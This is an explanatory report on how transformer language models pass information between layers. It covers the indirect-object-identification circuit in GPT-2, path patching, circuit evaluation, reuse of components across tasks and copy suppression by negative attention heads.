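# How Transformer Language Models Pass Information Between Layers and Suppress Items in Context

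## How transformer layers pass information to one another

A transformer language model, such as GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers modifies these vectors. A final step turns them into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

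Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each MLP neuron measures how far the position's vector points in one direction and adds a vector along another. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Head 8.6 means head 6 of layer 8, with both counts starting at zero.

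Results from an early layer often matter only many layers later. For example, in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". To predict it, a model can detect that "John" occurs twice and pass that information to the heads that copy a name into the prediction, which may be five or six layers later.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. No layer replaces this vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, and researchers call these two steps reading and writing. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, states the consequence as an exact sum. The vector that a layer receives at position *i*, where token $t_i$ stands, is

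$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here emb is the vector for the token itself, pos is a vector for its place in the text, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component *c*, a head or an MLP in an earlier layer, wrote at that position. (The Pythia models have no pos term, because position enters their attention scores by another route.)

Suppose head 3.0 writes a vector to the residual stream. Layers 4 to 8 add their own vectors, but the one from head 3.0 remains a separate term in the sum. Head 9.9 reads the stream by multiplying the whole sum by a matrix. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the result contains a term that comes from head 3.0 alone, just as it would if the two layers were adjacent. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the product of the later read matrix and the earlier write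 matrix "virtual weights", since it acts like a direct connection between the two layers.

Before each read, layer normalisation rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the vector's overall size. An analyst can still split the sum into its terms by fixing that factor at its value in a given run, but a large write by one component slightly shrinks every other term. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations for simplicity.

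Information written to the residual stream stays there unless something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this: certain neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and certain heads attend mainly to their own position and write back a negative copy. Cancelling would free up space in the stream, which is limited. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Components therefore have to share the stream, which they can do without much interference by using different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions. The individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

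Elhage and colleagues described the entire residual stream as a communication channel. Later work mostly uses the term for a low-dimensional subspace that one part of the model writes to and a later part reads from. This report uses that narrower sense from here on.

### What an attention head computes

A head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compress a 768-number stream vector to 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The fourth, $W_O$, expands 64 numbers back to 768. To update position *i*, the head compares the query from position *i* with the key from every position *j* up to and including *i*:

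$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{x_i^T\,(W_Q^T W_K)\,x_j}{8}$$

Softmax turns the scores for position *i* into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then takes the average of the values under those weights and expands it:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes once it attends there. Both are 768 by 768. Software never computes these products because that would be slow, but they are the natural objects to analyze. The outputs of the heads in a layer add together, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, so one can study each head alone.

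The split also limits what a single head can do. How much attention a source token receives depends on the QK matrix, but its effect per unit of attention depends only on the token itself. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with one-layer models, where a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

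"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that copying is the most common behavior it found in OV matrices. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had OV matrices that tend to raise the score of whatever token the head attends to. The paper tested for copying by checking whether the eigenvalues of the expanded matrix are mostly positive. It describes this test as suggestive but not conclusive, though the results agreed with inspection by hand. If copying is this common, a model needs some way to stop it when the attended token is the wrong one.

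### How an earlier write redirects attention

Consider a head that copies names, working at the last position of the prompt about Mary and John. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it attends only to the first mention of each name, and that both have a score of 2.0. Softmax gives each of them

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{2}} = 0.5$$

so the head copies both names equally. Now let an earlier head add a vector *w* to the stream at the last position. The query comes from that stream, so the score for "John" gains an extra term, $w^T(W_Q^T W_K)\,x_{\text{John}}/8$. Say this term comes to −3, while the matching term for "Mary" is zero. The scores are now 2.0 and −1.0, and the attention weights become

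$$\frac{7.39}{7.39+0.37} \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.37}{7.39+0.37} \approx 0.05$$

The ratio between two attention weights depends only on the gap between their scores, and a gap of 3 makes one weight about 20 times the other. Because the weights must add up to 1, lowering the score for "John" raises the weights of the other words. If a third word also had a score of 2.0, it and "Mary" would each get a weight of about 0.49, so lowering one item's score does not pick out the right answer among the others.

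### Three kinds of composition

In the example, a later head used an earlier head's output in its query. Elhage and colleagues call a head's use of an earlier head's output "composition". There are three kinds, depending on whether the output enters the later head's query, key or value. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied one case of each kind in GPT-2 small.

Key composition changes how an earlier position matches a query. The standard example is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by its effect, predicting B after a sequence A B … A. Suppose "Nadia Petrov" appears once in a text and "Nadia" has just appeared again. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Petrov" attends to the token before it and writes at "Petrov" that this token was "Nadia". The induction head's key at "Petrov"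 includes this information, so it matches the head's query at the second "Nadia". The head then attends to "Petrov" and copies it.

In value composition, an earlier layer's output changes what information a later head moves, but not which positions it attends to. For example, duplicate-token head 3.0 marks the second "John" as a repeat. Inhibition head 7.9 then attends to that "John" from the end of the prompt and moves the mark to the last position through its value vector.

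The numerical example shows query composition. Head 7.9 writes at the last position, where mover head 9.9 later computes its query, so head 7.9's output lowers head 9.9's attention to the first "John".

Value composition multiplies one OV matrix by another. Two heads composed this way act as a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern. For example, two previous-token heads together bring information from two tokens back. Query and key composition multiply an OV matrix by a QK matrix, and the result passes through softmax, so the heads can't be merged this way. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, only key composition was significant. That model had no MLPs, and the result is weak evidence of which kinds of composition dominate in larger models.

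### Why a head uses only a small part of the stream

Although a head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, everything it carries passes through 64 numbers in the middle. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, makes the consequence explicit. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\,u_k v_k^T$$

Each term has rank 1, which means that all its outputs lie along a single line. It measures how far the incoming vector points along a read direction $v_k$, multiplies that number by a gain $s_k$, and writes the result along an output direction $u_k$. If the gain is 5 and the stream has a component of 0.6 along $v_k$, the term writes a vector of length 3 along $u_k$, and it ignores everything else in the stream. The terms run from the largest gain to the smallest. (Merullo and colleagues write vectors as rows, not columns, so in their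 notation the letters for reading and writing trade places.)

A full 768-by-768 matrix could need 768 such terms, but a head's matrix needs at most 64 because the head passes information through only 64 numbers. A head's values therefore depend on only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a write that lies entirely in the other 704 doesn't affect them. The same limit applies to the query, key and output, and each of the four can use a different set of 64 directions.

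The 144 heads in GPT-2 small have 9,216 output directions in total, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so overlap is unavoidable. Whether two distant heads interact depends on whether the directions one writes line up with the directions the other reads. The composition score measures that alignment from the weights alone. Researchers can also compute it for single components of a head, so they label each one, and 8.6.2 means component 2 of head 8.6.

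### The indirect object identification task

Most of the evidence about suppression comes from prompts like the one about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Four labels mark the parts of a prompt:

| Label | Meaning | In the example |
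|---|---|---|
| IO | the name mentioned once, which is the right answer | "Mary" |
| S1 | first mention of the repeated name | the first "John" |
| S2 | second mention of the repeated name | the second "John" |
| END | the last position, where the model predicts | "to" |

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score for IO minus the score for the repeated name. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, which isolates the choice between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored IO higher 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives IO about 35 times the probability of the repeated name.

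Researchers call the set of heads and connections that produces a behaviour its circuit, and Wang and colleagues traced a 26-head circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. The task itself can be solved with far fewer heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task with six names. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, while a model with two heads in a single layer solved the task perfectly. The longer route through GPT-2 small reflects its training on ordinary text, for which the same heads also perform many other functions.

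### How researchers look inside

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that GPT-2's intermediate guesses often settle near the final answer well before the last layer. As its author says, the lens gives only a partial view. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the largest GPT-2 model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the last layers. The information needed to copy the word must have been present earlier, in a form that does not look like a prediction. The lens can miss signals between heads for the same reason.

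Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring the effect on the output. Zero ablation sets the contribution to 0. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average contribution. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the contribution with its average over a set of reference prompts.

A drop in performance after ablation shows that the model needed the component, but not that the component is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested IOI and five other tasks on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating the heads and MLPs that mattered for a task lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the ones that mattered for other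 tasks.

In activation patching, a more targeted method, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with different names, then copies one internal activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the logit difference falls sharply, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

### Two ways to suppress an item

A model can keep "John" out of its prediction by turning another head's attention away from the word. An inhibition head does this by writing a vector that lowers a mover head's score for S1, as in the softmax example. The inhibition head doesn't have to change the prediction score for "John" directly, because the mover head stops raising it.

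The alternative is output suppression. A token's logit measures how far the final stream vector points along that token's output direction, so a head that writes the opposite of the "John" direction lowers the logit for "John" without acting through another head. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small also contains heads of this type, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names as mover heads do but write the opposite of those names' output directions.

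An invented example illustrates the difference between the two routes. Suppose a mover head adds 10 to a name's logit when it gives that name all its attention. If it splits its attention equally between "Mary" and "John", each name gains 5 and the logit difference is 0. An attention signal that shifts the weights to 0.95 on "Mary" and 0.05 on "John" changes the gains to 9.5 and 0.5, a difference of 9. A head that instead subtracts 3 from the logit for "John" leaves the gains at 5 and 2, a difference of 3, without raising the logit for "Mary".

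Turning attention away only works on a later head, so it cannot happen in the last layer, and it does not counteract a word that another component has already promoted. Output suppression can happen in any layer and can counteract a word whichever component promoted it. In Adhikari's one-layer model, no head comes after another, so neither head can redirect the other's attention. Instead, one head promotes both names, and the other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one.

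An experimenter can tell the routes apart by holding the mover heads' attention weights fixed and then ablating the suspected head. If the ablation no longer has an effect, the head was working through the movers' attention. If the logit for "John" still rises, at least part of the suppression takes another route.

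## Patching experiments: how GPT-2 blocks the copying of a repeated name

Wang and colleagues introduced the idea of an inhibition head while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like the one about Mary and John. They started from a procedure that would solve the task: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They then looked for attention heads that carry out these steps, working backwards from the heads that write directly to the prediction to the heads that influence those, and so on down to the early layers.

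### Path patching

Activation patching is too blunt for this search, because every later layer responds to the replaced activation. Suppose that replacing the output of head 8.6 lowers the logit difference. Head 8.6 might write to the prediction directly, or redirect the attention of head 9.9, or act through a chain of several heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one route at a time. The researcher chooses a sender, such as head 8.6, and a receiver, such as the query of head 9.9, and runs the model four times:

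1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run a reference prompt and save the output of every head again.
3. Run the original prompt with head 8.6 set to its output from the reference prompt and every other head held at its original output. Save the query that head 9.9 computes under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt normally, except that head 9.9 uses the saved query. Compare the logit difference with that of an unmodified run.

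Because step 3 freezes the other heads, the change can't reach head 9.9 through any of them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" path includes any effects that pass through the MLPs in between. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The reference prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar is the same but no name repeats, so the swap removes the information the task depends on and little else. Mean ablation used averages over prompts of this kind. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, since every IOI prompt repeats a name.

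### Tracing the circuit backwards

With the final scores as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave IO an average of 0.59 of their attention. To check whether these three heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream vector at a name by each head's OV matrix and applied the model's final scoring step. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

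The next question was why these mover heads attend to IO. Their OV matrices copy whatever the heads attend to, and the key at IO, early in the sentence, probably contains little about the task, so the researchers turned to the queries. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. The researchers called these four "S-inhibition heads" because patching them all at once made the mover heads attend more to S1 and less to IO.

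The inhibition heads attend mainly from END to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. They turn attention away from S1 without attending to it, so an earlier head must have left information about S1 at the S2 position. Wang and colleagues found four such heads by path patching into the inhibition heads' values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they called duplicate-token heads, attend from S2 to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, written S1+1, as induction heads do. The researchers then patched into the induction heads' keys and found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

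These heads have the same roles outside the IOI templates. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token.

A few heads with weaker or less regular attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) joined the circuit because they affect the inhibition heads' keys. With eight backup heads, the total came to 26 of the model's 144 heads:

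| Class | Heads | Position where they work | Main target of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | names |
| Backup mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

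### The mechanism, position by position

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1+1 is "went". The previous-token heads record at "went" that the preceding token was "John".

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", using the information stored there. Both groups write a signal at the second "John" that marks the name as a repeat and gives the position of its earlier copy. Induction heads usually help the model predict the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, their output instead acts as a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not establish how.

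The inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this signal from the second "John" to the last position, "to". There it makes the mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" into the prediction.

### The token signal and the position signal

The inhibition heads could be writing which name to avoid or which place in the sentence to avoid. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary prompt both indicate the same word, so they built altered prompts in which the two signals indicate different words. They ran the model on an altered prompt, saved the outputs of the four inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt.

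In terms of the example, they made three kinds of change:

- Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first mention now stands where "Mary" stood. The token signal stays correct and the position signal becomes inverted.
- Changing the later subject gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both signals now indicate "Mary".
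- Replacing the names with random ones in the same pattern keeps the position signal correct and makes the token signal irrelevant to both original names.

Combining these changes gives six conditions, with the following logit differences on the original prompts:

| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
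| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer "John". Inverting only the token signal leaves it preferring "Mary", though less strongly. The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here *P* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. *T* is 1 for a correct token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for an inverted one. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the baseline for this formula. Inverting both signals in the output of only four heads makes the model favor the wrong name by about 24 to 1, when it had favored the right one by about 35 to 1.

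The position signal seems to encode the distance between S1 and S2. When the researchers replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with those from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56).

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with a different name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The token signal probably comes from S2, where the name's own vector is available to any head that attends there. Wang and colleagues could not say what form either signal takes in the residual stream, and later researchers used the model's weights to look for the subspaces that carry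 them.

### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in layers 9 to 11 had started to promote IO, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, had switched to promoting it too. The researchers called eight of these heads backup name mover heads, choosing them by a threshold on effect size that they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary mover heads even before the ablation, and the other four have more varied attention patterns.

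The researchers suggest that the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test the idea. The redundancy complicates ablation studies because the three heads that contribute most to the answer in a normal run look almost unnecessary when a researcher removes them. The list of heads in a circuit also depends partly on which other heads the researcher has already switched off.

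### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. They evaluated their own circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it except the MLPs.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of the difference.

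A circuit is **complete** if it includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two separate groups of heads that can each solve the task, a circuit containing only one group would look perfectly faithful. Removing that group from both the circuit and the model would expose the omission, because the model would still work and the circuit would fail. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads from each and compares the results, which should be close for every possible set.

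The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the head that increased the discrepancy most, found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's strictest test. One of these sets contained two mover heads, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not explain why such mixtures matter.

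The **minimality** test checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. A backup head looks useless while the main heads work, so the researcher can remove other heads before measuring the effect of the one in question. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some barely reached that threshold. The results for the four inhibition heads were much clearer, though none was enough on its own. With all four removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, and restoring only 7.9, 8.6 or 7.3 raised it to 0.92, 0.86 and 0.43 respectively.

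For comparison, the researchers built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker early heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, making it at least as faithful as the larger circuit. It was less complete when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the greedy search found similarly large discrepancies in both circuits. Faithfulness is therefore a weak guide to whether a circuit is the right one.

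### What the original study left unexplained

The researchers did not explain why the inhibition heads attend to S2. They also did not examine the duplicate-token heads' weights to confirm that those heads detect matching tokens and copy positions.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although knocking out the first layer's MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out all the later MLPs together brought the logit difference to −1.1, but knocking out any one of them had little effect.

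The evidence also comes from a narrow set of sentences, which use about 100 English first names, each a single token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced learned features through GPT-2 small on the same task. Its results agreed closely with the circuit of heads but differed subtly between prompts that open with "Mary and John" and those that open with "John and Mary".

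### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model works by suppressing any repeated name, it should make more errors when a prompt repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model did slightly better than usual, so the added length did not cause the errors. With "Mary" repeated, the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John".

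A model that simply deleted repeated names would have no basis for choosing here, yet GPT-2 small still chose correctly about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the full model with the 26-head circuit on prompts of this sort, using 200 prompts of each type:

| Prompt type | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
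|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| IO appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| IO appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The isolated circuit outperforms the full model when "Mary" also repeats. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The original analysis found that the duplicate-token and induction heads matter at S2, so the evaluation keeps their outputs at that position and replaces their outputs at other positions with averages. This erases the signal that would mark "Mary" as repeated. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John", so the evaluation procedure in effect determines which name the circuit suppresses.

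Nainani and colleagues then ran the circuit search again on the new prompts. The search found all the original heads, plus new connections from the extra name tokens. The overlap in connections was 92% when IO appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. The set of heads therefore generalizes to these prompts better than the three-step procedure the heads supposedly carry out.

A related weakness appears on ordinary IOI prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so its mistakes barely affect average scores. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model 99.5% of the time when the model was right, but only 15.2% of the time when it was wrong. In the remaining cases where the model was wrong, the circuit gave the correct answer.

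The 26-head circuit explains the model's correct answers well but its errors poorly, so Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the full model got 225 wrong. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the circuit's agreement with the model on those errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse. In one of the errors they traced, the restored heads changed the queries of the inhibition and mover heads, and the prediction switched from "Sara" to "Courtney". So heads outside the original circuit influence where the inhibition heads attend, at least on some prompts.

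### Reuse of the same heads on a second task

All of this evidence concerns one kind of sentence in one small model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found that some of the heads writing directly to its prediction did not attend to the two names. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) analyzed that model fully with path patching and found the same overall structure. Its inhibition heads are 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. One difference is that its negative head, 19.1, attends to S2 and lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model predict the correct name.

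They then applied the method to the Colored Objects task. After one worked example, the prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The task doesn't involve names or grammatical roles, but it also requires the model to pick one item from several in context. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors and was right 49.6% of the time.

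The circuit for this task begins and ends much like the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads connect the object in the question to its earlier mention, and mover heads copy a color into the prediction. Between these stages, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads, carry information about the requested object to the last position, where it directs the mover heads' attention. Blocking the content gatherer heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colors. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

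Among the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 (78%). The IOI circuit had three inhibition heads and the negative head in place of the Colored Objects circuit's three content gatherers.

The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colors, right and wrong. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt slightly improved the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads do a general job, directing their attention properly should fix the model's mistakes. They forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend only to the two wrong colors, with half their attention on each. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only head 19.1.

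As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right color held steady or rose.

This result is the study's best evidence that inhibition is a general function. The experimenters supplied the information about which colors were wrong, so the result shows only that the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads whatever the items are. On this task, the model evidently can't aim the inhibition heads correctly by itself. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object the question concerns may not be available by layers 12 and 13, where the inhibition heads are.

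Overlap with less similar tasks was much lower. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for predicting a plausible end year for a war also appeared in the IOI circuit. The circuit for recalling a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components, all of them mover heads.

The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrank with model size. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the top heads in both models were still mover heads, so the function may persist even where the heads differ. The check on these larger models covered only heads that write directly to the output, so it did not test their inhibition heads.

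There is less evidence from other model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models in the one-billion-parameter class for heads with suitable attention patterns. The leading inhibition candidates were heads 12.1 in Pythia 1B, 13.3 in OLMo 1B and 13.2 in OLMoE. They are only candidates because a head can have the right attention pattern without affecting the answer.

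### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

The 78% overlap could mean either that the two tasks share an algorithm or that the shared parts are ones the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani designed their 2026 study to distinguish these explanations by testing five models on IOI, arithmetic, logic and multiple-choice tasks.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the effect of patching every head and every MLP block, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers. The median was 88.6% when they estimated effects with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so by this measure a model uses mostly the same components across prompts for the same task.

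Specificity was much weaker. The gap between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's was 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. Under EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (56% of the components in either circuit appeared in both). The two methods' circuits for the *same* task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

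Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit caused a drop 29.4 points larger than ablating another task's, but a typical task circuit contained only 3.9% of the neurons in each prompt's circuit.

These results weaken the inference from shared heads to a shared algorithm, but they don't overturn the finding about GPT-2 medium. Li and Subramani's circuits include MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out, and the overlap is mostly in those blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six tasks' circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, and two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Merullo and colleagues also had evidence besides overlap, since redirecting the inhibition heads changed the mover heads in the predicted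 way.

Surprisingly, removing the components that belonged only to the IOI circuit hurt performance on IOI itself hardly more than removing random components of the same types, and removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Part of the reason may be that all five models solved IOI perfectly before ablation, so their preference for the right name could shrink a great deal before accuracy fell. Backup heads could hide the loss further.

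Li and Subramani offer another explanation based on a test on Gemma 2 2B. They split the model's activations into learned features and ablated the 256 that most IOI prompts had in common. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

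## Ablation and decoding experiments: lowering the score of words already used

On IOI prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and lower its score, although "Mary" is the right answer. Head 10.7's behavior makes more sense on ordinary web text, where *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that it mostly stops the model from repeating a word that earlier layers have wrongly predicted. The paper calls this "copy suppression" and uses "negative heads" for heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens.

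### Three steps in head 10.7

Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war".

1. Components in the earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the context.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes roughly the opposite of the output direction of "love". The score for "love" falls and "war" comes out on top.

When the researchers ablate head 10.7, GPT-2 small completes the phrase as "love and love".

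Head 10.7 acts after the copying, unlike an inhibition head. Its query comes from a stream that already contains the prediction, and its output reaches the final scores without passing through another head.

McDougall and colleagues looked for the three steps in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text. They measured how much the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) rose when they mean-ablated head 10.7. The 5% of predictions where the head mattered most accounted for half of its benefit. The researchers sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions. The logit lens had to show a word from the context among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, that word had to be one of the two the head attended to most, and it had to be among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.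 Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

### What the weights predict

McDougall and colleagues used the weights of head 10.7 to run a check that does not depend on the choice of prompts. They built a table with a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each column gives the change in every token's score when the head attends only to that column's token. They represented the attended token by the output of the model's first MLP instead of the raw token vector, because GPT-2 small relies on that output to identify tokens in later layers.

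If the head suppresses what it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the most negative in its column. It was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". Seeing "the" once doesn't make it more likely to appear later, so there may be little copying of these words to suppress. The result also held on real text, where tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

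A second table covers attention. The query is the output direction of one token, as if the model were predicting only that token, and the keys are all the tokens that might appear in the context. For 95.72% of tokens, the key that best matched the query was the same token.

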